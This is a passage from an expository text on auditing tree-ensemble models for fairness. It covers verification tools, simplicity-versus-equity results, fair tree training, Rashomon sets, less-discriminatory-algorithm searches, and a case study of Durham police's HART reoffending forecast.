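Testing tools instead submit made-up applicants to the model and look for decisions that change. They can prove that a model fails by finding one such case, but they can't prove that it passes, however many applicants they try. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, gave four testing tools an hour for each of ten combinations of data set and protected attribute. For race in data about the bar exam, two of the tools found no violations, although about 0.09% of the possible inputs were violations. For gender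 in the same data, all four tools found no violations because none existed. An auditor who had used only one of the two tools that missed the race violations could not have told the two cases apart.

A small model is easy to check by hand. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three boosted trees that decide on loans using income (from 0 to 1,000), age (from 0 to 100) and race (coded from 0 to 4). The table shows the sum of the three trees' outputs for every kind of applicant, and a positive total means approval.

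| Income | Age | Race 0 or 1 | Race 2 | Race 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 | Under 50 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| Under 300 | 50 or over | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 300 to 599 | Under 50 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| 300 to 599 | 50 or over | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 600 or more | Under 50 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 600 or more | 50 or over | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Race affects the total in every row, but it changes the decision only in the second and fourth, so all the violations involve people aged 50 or over with incomes under 600.

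Larger ensembles have far too many boxes for such a table. Finding even one violating pair is NP-hard, as Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*.

### Guarantees that a person can read

A verdict of "fair" or "unfair" is of limited use, because most models fail somewhere. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier check of this kind that passed only two of 40 models. Its method produces conditions that guarantee a model passes the flip test. For the three trees above, the conditions would be "under 50" and "income of 600 or more". Anyone who meets either condition gets the same decision whatever their race.

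The method has two steps. The first uses a program designed to study attacks on classifiers, and treats the protected attribute as something an attacker can change at will. The program returns a set of suspect boxes that together contain everyone whose decision could change. The boxes may also contain some people whose decision could not change, because the program approximates to save time.

The second step looks for short conditions that avoid all the suspect boxes. The algorithm starts with single conditions and, if one overlaps a suspect box, combines it with another and tries again. Suppose one suspect box covers values of $x_1$ from 1 to 5 and of $x_2$ from 3 to 8, and another covers $x_1$ from 4 to 7 and $x_2$ from 2 to 6. The condition $x_1>5$ overlaps the second box and $x_2>6$ overlaps the first, but together they avoid both. The conditions get longer with each round. A user can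 stop after any round and rely on the conditions found so far, while a complete run covers everything outside the suspect boxes.

Calzavara and colleagues tried this on random forests of up to 13 trees, with sex as the protected attribute. They looked at people in the test set and at 100,000 randomly generated inputs. The table shows results for the largest forests, which had trees up to six levels deep.

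| Data set | Accuracy | Test cases in suspect boxes | Random inputs in suspect boxes | Time for six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income (45,222 records) | 84% | 0.6% | 23.5% | About 30 minutes |
| German credit (1,000) | 73% | 37.5% | 48.6% | 5 minutes |
| Health insurance (166,842) | 81% | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

The times are for the second step. The first step took only six seconds for the income forest, according to Calzavara and colleagues.

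Short guarantees covered most of the cases outside the suspect boxes. On the income data, guarantees with at most four conditions covered more than 90% of these cases. Two conditions were enough for nearly all the health cases, and five covered around 80% of the German credit cases. The algorithm can produce many guarantees, but an auditor doesn't need to read them all. The ten most useful covered around 90% of the test cases for income and health, and the 20 most useful covered 80% for German credit.

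One of the German guarantees applies to people who have savings on record but no checking account or other instalment plans. For this group, changing a person's sex in the data cannot change the predicted credit risk. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that the savings give the model enough information to predict risk without using sex. That is possible, but the guarantee would also hold if the forest gave everyone in the group the same rating for a bad reason.

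In the German data, the suspect boxes contained 23.0% of the test cases for the smallest forest, which had five trees of five levels, and 37.5% for the largest. Accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%, or two people in a test set of 200. Some of the increase in suspect cases may come from the approximation in the first step, but a lender should probably ask whether the larger forest is worth having.

### How often does a model fail?

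BoxQTE, the tool that Zhao and colleagues built, measures the share of possible inputs for which a model is fair. Its definition of fairness has two settings. The tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ is how far two people can differ on feature $i$ and still count as similar. The confidence threshold $\kappa$ excludes decisions about which the model is unsure. A model $f$ is fair if, for any two people $x$ and $x'$ who differ in a protected attribute,

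$$|x_i-x'_i|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{for every other feature } i,\ \text{ and } f_c(x)>\kappa,\ \text{ imply }\ f(x)=f(x').$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to its own decision, which is never below 0.5. With zero tolerance and a threshold of 0.5, the definition is equivalent to the flip test.

With those settings, about 30% of the possible inputs in the three-tree example fail, so the model scores 0.70. But the totals in the two failing rows are all close to zero, and the model's confidence there never exceeds 0.69. If the auditor raises the threshold to 0.7, the model gets a perfect score without changing any of its decisions. Zhao and colleagues justify the threshold by pointing out that organisations often exclude low-confidence outputs from decision-making. That makes sense for a lender that sends doubtful cases to a loan officer, but the threshold would hide real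 violations if the lender acted on every output.

BoxQTE looks for violations by giving a solver a list of conditions on two applicants. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying all the conditions or proves that none exist. For every path in every tree, one condition is that if an applicant's features fall within the path's box, the tree outputs the value at the path's leaf. Other conditions require the two applicants to differ in the protected attribute, to be within the tolerance on everything else, and to get opposite decisions, with enough confidence in the first applicant's decision.

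Each solution corresponds to a pair of boxes. BoxQTE computes which part of the first box is close enough to the second, records that part as unfair, and has the solver search elsewhere. It repeats this until the solver proves that no solutions remain.

For a large ensemble this may take too long, so BoxQTE also gives a lower and an upper bound that a user can read at any time. Ignoring the confidence threshold, suppose that the whole input space has size $T$, and that the boxes checked so far have size $C$, of which $U$ is unfair. Then

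$$\frac{C-U}{T}\ \le\ \text{score}\ \le\ \frac{T-U}{T}.$$

The lower bound is the score if all the unchecked space is unfair, and the upper bound is the score if it is all fair. If the tool has checked 60% of the space and found 6% of the whole space to be unfair, the score is between 0.54 and 0.94. Checking the biggest boxes first brings the bounds together sooner. In one run, they were 0.014 apart after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 without this ordering.

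Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on boosted ensembles of 50 trees, each three levels deep. The table shows the exact results with zero tolerance and no confidence threshold.

| Data set | Protected attribute | Inputs where changing it can change the decision | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income | Age | 0.36% | 26 |
| US income | Race | 0 | Under 0.1 |
| US income | Gender | 0 | Under 0.1 |
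| Bank marketing | Age | 8.17% | 102 |
| COMPAS | Race | 2.85% | 34 |
| COMPAS | Gender | 1.46% | 34 |
| German credit | Age | 0.04% | 27 |
| German credit | Gender | 2.19% | 31 |
| Bar exam | Race | 0.09% | 226 |
| Bar exam | Gender | 0 | Under 0.1 |

The three perfect scores came almost instantly, presumably because none of the trees split on those attributes. BoxQTE also finished all 15 harder runs, which allowed other features to vary by a tenth of their range. It averaged 131 seconds over all 25 runs, though the slowest took 557 of the 600 seconds allowed. Zhao and colleagues also adapted a method from neural networks that keeps splitting the input space until each piece contains no violations. The best version of that method finished only nine of the 25 runs.

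Each result applies only to the model tested, not to every model trained on the same data, so a lender that retrains its model would need a new proof. For gender in the German credit data, BoxQTE found violations in about 2% of the input space, while Calzavara and colleagues could not rule them out for nearly half of their random inputs. The larger figure is only an upper limit. The models also differed, since one was a boosted ensemble of shallow trees and the other a forest of deeper trees.

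### How large a model can be checked

Fifty trees of three levels contain at most 350 tests, while the forest used by Durham police had 4.2 million. Zhao and colleagues found that more or deeper trees hardly improved accuracy on their five data sets, so a lender with similar data might not need a bigger model. But the work of checking an ensemble grows with the number of pairs of boxes, and so rises steeply with the ensemble's size.

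Approximation helps somewhat. XCount, a tool described by Naik and colleagues, estimates how many regions of the input space contain violations, with a stated probability that the estimate is within a given margin of error. It splits the problem into parts, counts them in parallel and corrects for overlap. In 3,194 tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with three to six levels each, it was about ten times faster than other counting methods. Even the largest of these ensembles could have no more than 6,300 splits, far fewer than a forest of 500 deep trees would have.

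### Training a model to pass

Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation*, had already made this kind of proof part of training. Their program keeps a population of 32 trees, repeatedly combines and alters them, and favours those with the best scores. Accuracy counts for 90% of a tree's score. The other 10% comes from the share of training records for which the program can prove that all similar people would get the same decision. These proofs cover only people similar to somebody in the data, not the whole input space.

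On five data sets, the resulting trees were 74.9% accurate on average, compared with 78.4% for random forests. When only the protected category changed, the trees gave the same decision for practically all the test records, while the forests did so for 65%. However, a model that gives everyone the same decision also treats similar people alike, and the typical tree for the German credit data was barely more accurate than such a model could be. It had only two leaves and was right 72% of the time, while predicting the most common outcome for every test case would have been right 71% of the time.

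### What a tolerance changes

Two real applicants are rarely identical except for their race or sex, so it makes sense to allow small differences in other features. But even a small tolerance can change what the test measures. When Ranzato and colleagues also let numerical features vary slightly, the random forests' average score fell from 65% to 47%. On their data about crime in American communities, the forest scored 86% when only the state changed, but 32% when the numerical features could vary, whether or not the state changed too. The state therefore had almost nothing to do with the extra failures.

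Any cut-off on a numerical feature can cause such failures. Suppose the lender counts £30,000 or more as a high income and ignores group, as before. A southern applicant from A who earns £30,200 gets a loan, and one from B who earns £29,800 does not. If incomes within £500 of each other count as similar, this pair is a violation, although swapping their groups would change neither decision.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that a tolerance makes such violations inevitable, and their confidence threshold is partly meant to ease this problem. It should work well for a model whose confidence falls gradually near a cut-off, but a tree's confidence can stay high on both sides. The lender's tree gives southerners just above the income cut-off a 90% chance of repaying and those just below it 22%. Its confidence is therefore 90% in the first decision and 78% in the second, so a threshold of 0.7 would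 exclude neither.

In the three-tree example, the model approves a loan with 91% confidence for an applicant aged 48 with an income of 400 and race code 0. Race makes no difference to the decision at that age. With a tolerance of five years, however, this applicant counts as a violation, because the model rejects a 51-year-old with the same income and race code 2. An auditor who uses a tolerance should therefore also run the test without one, to see how many of the violations come from the protected attribute itself.

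### Shares of inputs and shares of people

A score of 0.97 does not mean a model is fair to 97% of applicants. The score for the three trees gives equal weight to every age from 0 to 100, so five-year-olds count as much as 40-year-olds. Random inputs can also combine features in ways that rarely occur in real life. On the income data, Calzavara and colleagues found that 23.5% of random inputs fell in suspect boxes, but only 0.6% of test cases did.

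The score can also be far too reassuring, as when violations cover 2% of the input space but most applicants fall in that 2%. XCount has a similar problem because it counts regions, giving an empty region the same weight as one with thousands of people.

Calzavara and colleagues argue that an audit should look beyond the test data because small minorities may have few records there. This is a good reason to check the whole input space, but the share of that space where violations occur is a poor measure of how many people a model harms. An auditor with applicants' records can count the real people in the boxes where violations occur. Naik and colleagues mention an earlier tool that looks for violating pairs close to the real data.

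### A perfect score and a gap of 0.35

BoxQTE with zero tolerance would give the lender's tree a perfect score, although its gap in approvals is 0.35. Both results are correct, because the flip test changes a person's group but not their income or postcode, which produce the whole gap.

The perfect score for gender on the US income data may be similar. Zhao and colleagues did not report that model's gap between men and women, but the forests that Little, Navarro and colleagues trained on the same data did have a gap, mostly because of the "husband" category. A flip test would change a husband's gender to female but leave the "husband" category in place, so the model could make the same prediction.

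A model can also narrow the gap while still failing the flip test. Suppose the lender started approving low-income southerners from B but still refused those from A. It would then approve all of B and 90% of A, so the gap would shrink to 0.10, now in B's favour. But the decisions for all 55 low-income southerners would depend on their group, and the lender might well be discriminating directly against the ten from A.

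The proof is therefore useful evidence against a claim of direct discrimination, but it does not answer a claim of indirect discrimination.

An auditor who suspects a proxy can add it to the attributes that the solver may change. If the auditor adds postcode, the lender's tree fails for all 100 low-income applicants, and the method of Calzavara and colleagues would return "high income" as the only guarantee. The check then shows exactly where postcode matters, but it treats every use of postcode as a violation, including any that the lender could justify. The auditor also has to know beforehand that postcode is worth adding, because the solver works from the model file alone.

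## Does a simpler tree model treat groups more fairly?

An auditor who traces the lender's gap to postcode might ask the lender to stop using postcode. The simpler tree, which uses only income, reduces the gap from 0.35 to 0.20, but only because the lender turns away more people in both groups. It approves 100 people instead of 145, and 15 of the 45 no longer approved belong to group B. Those 15 are low-income northerners, four in five of whom would have repaid.

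### A theorem about simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, studied what happens in general when a rule treats different people as if they were the same. In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants by score and accepts a fixed share of them from the top. Each applicant has a true value $f(x)$, such as the chance of repaying, which depends on their features $x$ but not on their group. Group B is disadvantaged in the sense that its members less often have good records:

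$$f(x)>f(x')\ \Rightarrow\ \frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,B)}>\frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',B)}.$$

Here $\mu(x,A)$ is the share of the population that belongs to A and has the features $x$. The condition means that the ratio of A to B is higher among people with better records.

A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the rule simple if each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as a leaf of a tree does. They judge a rule by its efficiency, the average true value of the people it accepts, and by its equity, the share of those people who belong to B. They proved two results about rules that put people with different true values in the same cell:

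- For every simple rule, there is a more complicated one that is at least as efficient and equitable at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate.
- If a rule ignores group membership, splitting its cells by group makes it more efficient and less equitable.

To see both results in the loan data, suppose the lender can make 145 loans, as many as the three-leaf tree approves. The lender ranks applicants by expected repayment. If there are too few loans left for everyone in a cell, it picks among them at random.

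| What the ranking uses | Loans that go to B | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 77% |
| Income, with B's low-income northerners in a cell of their own | 49% | 79% |
| Income and group | 31% | 81% |
| Income and postcode | 38% | 87% |

The second row is better than the first in both columns, as the first result implies. In the third row, using group membership raises repayment but sharply reduces B's share, which is an example of the second result.

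The lender's tree would change in the same way. Without postcode, all low-income applicants share a leaf with a repayment rate of 48%. In that leaf, 65% of group A would repay but only 36% of group B, because most of A's low-income members live in the north and most of B's live in the south. A tree given group membership as an input would therefore split on it. It would approve all of A but only the 40 high-income members of B, for a gap of 0.60. The error rate would fall from 29% to 23%, so a lender interested only in accuracy would want this tree. If the lender had kept postcode, group membership would have added no predictive information, since people in A and B with the same income and postcode repay at the same rate.

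### Why merging people has this effect

The second result follows almost directly from the disadvantage condition. When a cell merges good and bad records, a larger share of group A's records are good, so A's average in that cell is higher than group B's. Splitting the cell by group therefore moves A up the ranking and B down.

The proof of the first result relies on finding people whom a cell has placed too low or too high. If a cell contains both groups, the decision-maker can usually separate out some of B's strongest members and rank them higher, or some of A's weakest members and rank them lower. Either change improves both efficiency and equity.

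The hard case is a rule whose merged cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must score at least one person in A above a person in B with identical features. In the ranking by income and group, a low-income northerner scores 65% in A but 36% in B, although the true score for both is 80%. Moving B's 15 low-income northerners up to their true score raises B's share of the loans from 31% to 38% and the repayment rate from 81% to 84%.

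Knowing an applicant's group can even be more useful than knowing a fact that affects whether they are qualified. In another example from the paper, an applicant is qualified if at least two of three facts are in their favour. Suppose each fact is favourable for 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and the groups are the same size. A decision-maker must accept half the applicants but can check only one thing about each. If they check one of the facts, 91% of those they accept are qualified, compared with 97% if they check the group.

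Something similar may happen when employers decide with less information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record used race to guess it.

### How far the theorem reaches

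The better rule in the first result may have to use group membership. In the loan example, it moves northerners up the ranking if they belong to B but not if they belong to A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this by pointing out that many institutions already consider some kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up. They add that people need to know the drawbacks of banning the use of group membership to judge whether a ban is worthwhile. But a lender that used ethnic group to rank people would probably be discriminating directly.

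If the lender cannot use the group, the obvious way to improve its model is to restore the postcode question for everybody. That raises repayment from 77% to 87% but lowers B's share of the loans from 46% to 38%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with the same pattern, in which ranking by true value is less equitable than a simple ranking at some acceptance rates. So the theorem does not guarantee that a more complex model will be fairer if it has to ignore the group.

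The second result still matters where the law forbids using the group, because a model can use proxies instead. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's first language, which is related to group but does not help predict repayment once income and postcode are known. If the lender drops postcode, language starts to help predict repayment, and a learning algorithm may well use it. An auditor who asks for a feature to be removed should therefore check what the retrained model uses instead.

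The disadvantage condition is also fairly strong. The full loan table does not satisfy it, since A outnumbers B 2 to 1 among low-income northerners but only 1.5 to 1 among high-income people, who repay more often. The example works because the condition holds within the low-income leaf, the only one that merges people with different repayment rates. A higher average for A is not enough to satisfy the condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which A's average is 0.182 and B's is 0.174, but B's average is higher at each value of one important feature (Simpson's paradox). If a rule is based on that feature, splitting it by group makes it both more efficient and more equitable.

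The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and the change made in the proof may affect only a tiny fraction of applicants. It also assumes the true values are known, but a lender has to estimate them from a limited number of past loans, and a more complex model may estimate them badly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, so the theorem doesn't cover the scorecards that Rudin often recommends.

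Even a large ensemble, such as a forest of 500 trees, gives the same prediction to some applicants who differ in how likely they are to repay, because no lender records everything that affects repayment.

### Growing trees with a fairness penalty

The theorem compares possible rules, but a developer also needs a way to find a good one. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, changed how a tree chooses its splits, much as Kamiran and colleagues had in 2010. They subtracted from each split's usual score a penalty for how well it also separates the groups:

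$$G_{\text{fair}} = G_{\text{outcome}} - G_{\text{group}}.$$

Both terms are drops in Gini impurity, rescaled so that the maximum impurity is 1. At the top of the tree for the loan data, income scores 0.176 − 0.040 = 0.136 and postcode scores 0.109 − 0.250 = −0.141, so the tree splits on income. Among low-income applicants, however, postcode separates the outcomes well enough to score 0.335 − 0.233 = 0.102, so the tree splits on postcode there. The penalty therefore changes neither the lender's tree nor the gap of 0.35.

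On real data, the penalty eliminated the differences between groups in the average prediction of Raff and colleagues' forests.

| Data set (attribute) | Ordinary tree: accuracy, gap | Ordinary forest: accuracy, gap | Fair forest: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income (sex) | 84%, 0.36 | 85%, 0.30 | 75%, 0 |
| German credit (age) | 69%, 0.04 | 70%, 0.01 | 70%, 0 |
| Hospital stays (age) | 84%, 0.02 | 85%, 0.00 | 85%, 0 |

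The fair forests probably gave almost everyone the same prediction, which makes their results less impressive. About 75% of the people in the income data earn under $50,000, and 70% of those in the German data have good credit, so a model could match the fair forests' accuracy on both by giving everyone the same answer. The fair forests' predictions for each person also matched those for the most similar people in the data, and their accuracy on the German data was 70% whichever feature the researchers chose to protect.

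The ordinary forests had smaller gaps than the ordinary trees on all three data sets, which is some evidence against the idea that a single tree is fairer. But these were untuned trees rather than small, readable ones.

### Choosing the best small tree within a limit

A developer can instead set a maximum gap and search for the most accurate tree that stays within it. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) does this by writing the whole tree as an optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which feature each node tests, what each leaf predicts and which path each training record takes. The solver maximises the number of correct predictions while keeping the gap no larger than $\delta$. The developer can limit the gap in error rates instead of approval rates, or require equal treatment only among people with, for example, the same number of past offences.

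With only two features, the lender's choices are few enough to list.

| Largest gap allowed | Most accurate rule | Actual gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or more | Refuse only the low-income south | 0.35 | 15.5% |
| From 0.20 to just under 0.35 | Approve only high incomes | 0.20 | 29% |
| Under 0.20 | Approve everybody | 0 | 31% |

Lowering the limit from 0.35 to 0.34 nearly doubles the errors, because no rule lies between them. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, points out that in general, requiring a model to be interpretable can only shrink the set of models to choose from. A lender with more features would have more small trees available, and the steps between them would usually be smaller.

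Jo and colleagues tested trees of up to three levels on data about reoffending, income and German credit, and compared them with several other methods for making models fairer, including some applied to random forests and neural networks. The largest trees had 15 nodes, while the forests had between about 18,000 and 274,000. At the same level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on test data than the small trees. This is a modest loss of accuracy for a model that fits on a page, though a large lender might consider it significant.

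The small trees consistently reached disparities close to zero, which the other methods rarely did, because the developer could set the limit on disparity directly. They were also about two points more accurate than trees from the method of Kamiran and colleagues. However, accuracy on the reoffending data ranged from 68% down to 55%. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is right about 55% of the time, so some of the trees with the smallest disparities may have done little better than that.

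The search is also slow. Many of the three-level trees had not been proven optimal when the three-hour limit ran out. For the income data, the researchers trained on data from only 2,700 people.

### Making an ensemble smaller and fairer

Simplicity and fairness can also improve together when starting from a forest. Carrizosa, Kurishchenko and Romero Morales (2025), in *On enhancing the explainability and fairness of tree ensembles*, used optimisation to build an ensemble that makes few errors, uses few features and is accurate enough for a chosen sensitive group. The number of yes-or-no variables in the optimisation problem does not grow with the number of records, so the method can handle large data sets. They report that the ensemble was much fairer than a random forest without making more errors.

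An earlier version of the work appears in Kurishchenko's thesis, *Novel Mathematical Optimization Models for Explainable and Fair Machine Learning* (2024), with tests on diabetes records and the COMPAS reoffending data. Some of its ensembles consist of stumps, trees with one question each, so a person can read them much as they would read an explainable boosting machine without pair terms.

These results do not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who proved that some better rule exists but not that an ordinary random forest is one. The two papers also measure fairness differently. Carrizosa and colleagues control how often the model is right about the sensitive group, rather than how many of its members get the favourable decision. The lender's three-leaf tree is right for 86% of A and 83% of B, so it would look quite fair by this measure despite its gap of 0.35.

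### Listing all the good trees

A developer who doesn't want to fix a limit in advance can look at all the good trees and then choose. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first method for listing every almost-optimal small tree. A tree's score is again its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and TreeFARMS lists every tree whose score is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the lowest possible.

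Ten yes-or-no features allow more than $9\times10^{20}$ trees of up to four levels, which is too many to check one by one. TreeFARMS first finds the lowest loss any tree can achieve. It then builds trees piece by piece and calculates the lowest loss each unfinished tree could still reach. If that loss is too high, it discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

In the loan data, with the same penalty of 0.03 per leaf as before, the three-leaf tree has the lowest penalized error, 0.245, and a margin of 10% allows values up to about 0.27. No tree can make fewer than 31 errors, so every four-leaf tree has a penalized error of at least 0.275, and the program can rule these trees out without growing them. Only two trees remain, one that splits on income first and one that splits on postcode first. They make the same 200 decisions, so choosing between them cannot reduce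 the gap. The lender would have to widen the margin to 39% to include a tree with a smaller gap, and that tree approves everybody.

Real data sets can have many more trees to choose from. TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds for one small data set, and $10^{12}$ for the COMPAS data with a looser margin. The program stores shared branches only once, and a developer can draw random samples when a set is too large to store. Growing a random forest is a poor substitute for this search. In one comparison, only 196 of a forest's 767 different trees were good enough to belong to the set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a more efficient way to compute such sets.

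Xin and colleagues suggested using the Rashomon set to find fairer trees but did not test this. Hsu and colleagues (2026) have since tested it and, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), found that these sets contain trees that do as well on criteria such as fairness as trees optimised directly for those criteria. A developer could therefore compute the set once and compare its trees on several measures of fairness, instead of running a new search for each measure.

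The choice of tree also matters to individuals. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that about 52% of people got conflicting predictions from a set of more than two million trees. This figure counts a person even if only one tree disagrees with the rest, so most of these people may not be close calls. Still, a refused applicant could reasonably ask why the lender chose a tree that refuses her over an equally good one that would approve her.

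### Do the gains last on new data?

In a US disparate-impact case, a company can defend an unequal outcome as a business necessity, and the plaintiff can reply by presenting a less discriminatory model that serves the business equally well. Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, plaintiffs in credit cases need a different legal basis for such claims.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why good results on existing data do not prove that a model is a real alternative. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the existing data who repaid, refuses everyone who defaulted, and approves every new applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the existing data and would leave no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but no lender could use it.

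If the lender applied its three-leaf tree to new samples of 100 people from each group, the gap between groups would typically vary by about 0.06 through chance. If a developer searches millions of trees for the one with the smallest gap in a single sample, that small gap will therefore be partly due to chance. Laufer and colleagues cite a warning by Black and colleagues that companies could exploit this by reporting fairness gains on training data, a practice they call "D-hacking". The remedy is to choose the tree on one set of records and measure its gap on another.

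Laufer and colleagues argue that a court with no unused records for such a test should ask whether the proposed model is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with that of the original, since simpler models tend to hold up better on new data. This gives small trees an advantage apart from their readability. A plaintiff who proposes a tree with five leaves is less likely to have fitted it to chance patterns in the data than one who proposes a forest.

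Laufer and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by generating random alternatives to its model. On held-out US income data, disparities fell significantly for every type of model, and the random forest became more useful to the business. They found no significant gains on the other held-out data. They proved that finding a less discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, but they expect that companies can still find worthwhile improvements.

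*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives developers a rule for when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The developer keeps retraining the model on new samples of the data, and after each round calculates an upper bound on how much another round is likely to help. The search ends when the bound falls below a level chosen in advance, and the company can show a regulator the record of this process. In almost every combination of model and data set, the best and worst retrained models were less than 5% apart, so retraining alone seems unlikely to remove a large gap between groups. These experiments used small public data sets with relatively few features, and a large lender with richer records might achieve larger improvements.

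## What did audits of tree models in public use find?

Researchers usually test auditing methods on public data sets that contain features, group labels and outcomes. Auditors of models used by public authorities rarely get all three. Police in Durham, England, used a random forest to predict reoffending, Rotterdam used a boosted ensemble to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and Amsterdam piloted an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on welfare applications. All three authorities have stopped using their models. Outsiders had different access to each model, so they learned different things about each.

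### Durham's forecasts of reoffending

After an arrest in England, a custody officer helps decide whether the suspect faces charges. Durham Constabulary and Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at Cambridge, built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to inform this decision. HART forecasts whether a suspect will commit a serious offence in the next two years (high risk), only less serious ones (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Moderate-risk suspects, but not high-risk ones, could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

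Urwin (2016) describes the model in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. It has 509 trees, each with one vote, grown from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Most of its 34 predictors concern the suspect's age and criminal record. The others include gender, the number of police intelligence reports on the suspect, and two predictors based on postcode. The developers set the model up to avoid rating future serious offenders as low risk, and accepted that it would therefore overestimate other people's risk.

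The forest contains more than 4.2 million decision points, or about 8,000 per tree. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that the decision points could be made public but would take a huge amount of time and effort to understand. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that the source code does not seem to have become public. Outsiders therefore had to work from the list of predictors and the published accuracy figures.

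Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which the developers had used to build it. The table compares the results with the developers' first estimate, which came from the training records that each tree had left out.

| Measure | First estimate | 2013 arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious reoffenders whom HART had rated high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
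| People rated high risk who committed a serious offence | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| People rated low risk who committed a serious offence | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, calculated that random guesses in the right proportions would have been correct 41% of the time. Rating everybody as moderate risk, a stricter comparison, would have been correct for 48%. HART did better than either, but two-thirds of the people it rated as high risk did not go on to commit a serious offence. The last row is more reassuring, because the low-risk group committed serious offences at only a fifth of the average rate for all suspects, which was about 12%.

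However, "committed an offence" here means that the police arrested the person again. Urwin examined three people whom HART had rated low risk but the study counted as serious offenders. The police took no further action against two of them after the later arrest, and a court found the third not guilty. The study's measure of accuracy therefore depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest, as do the outcomes used to train HART.

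### The postcode problem

HART's two postcode predictors were the first part of the suspect's postcode and a code from Mosaic, a marketing product in which the company Experian sorts neighbourhoods into social types. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* lists "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth" among these types. Experian's description of "Asian Heritage" referred to extended families, cheap terraced houses and low-paid jobs. Ethnic background is not among the 34 predictors that Urwin lists, but one value of the Mosaic code was an explicit proxy for it. Someone reading the forest would have found tests on a code and would have needed Experian's descriptions to understand them.

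In a 2017 study that Fair Trials quotes, the developers warned of another danger. If the police concentrated on postcodes with high forecasts, they would arrest more people there. Those arrests would become training data for the next version of the model, which would then rate the same postcodes as even riskier. There is no evidence in these studies that this happened. HART's forecasts were about people already in custody, so this feedback loop would also have required the police to use them when deciding where to patrol.

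According to the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, the developers told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a particular postcode "has no direct impact on the result", because the forest combines it with all the other predictors. Postcode could not determine a forecast by itself, but it could change the result when the trees' vote was close. In one of Urwin's cases, 198 trees voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. If a different postcode had moved two trees from low to moderate, the forecast would have changed.

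Urwin found that forecasts differed significantly between postcodes. This does not show how much the postcode itself mattered, because people in different places may also have different criminal records. Anyone with the model file could have measured the postcode's own effect by changing only the suspects' postcodes and running the forest again.

Scantamburlo and colleagues concluded that they could not judge HART's fairness, because Durham had not provided the necessary figures for protected groups. Urwin's thesis does give the share of men in each risk group: 77% for low risk, 84% for moderate and 94% for high, so HART rated about 21% of men and 7% of women as high risk. But men may reoffend more seriously, and without outcomes for each sex, nobody can tell whether HART overestimated men's risk.

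An audit by ethnicity would have been difficult even with full access. The 95 variables in Urwin's data did not include ethnicity, and 97% of people arrested in Durham were white. If that share held for the 2013 data, only about 450 custody events involved people who were not white, and perhaps 50 of those led to a serious offence. With so few cases, an auditor could have missed a large difference in error rates.

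### HART and the custody officers

Durham also asked its officers to make their own forecasts without seeing HART's. In an early sample of 888 custody events, the officers rated 6% of suspects as high risk and HART rated 15%. The officers agreed with only about a tenth of HART's high-risk ratings.

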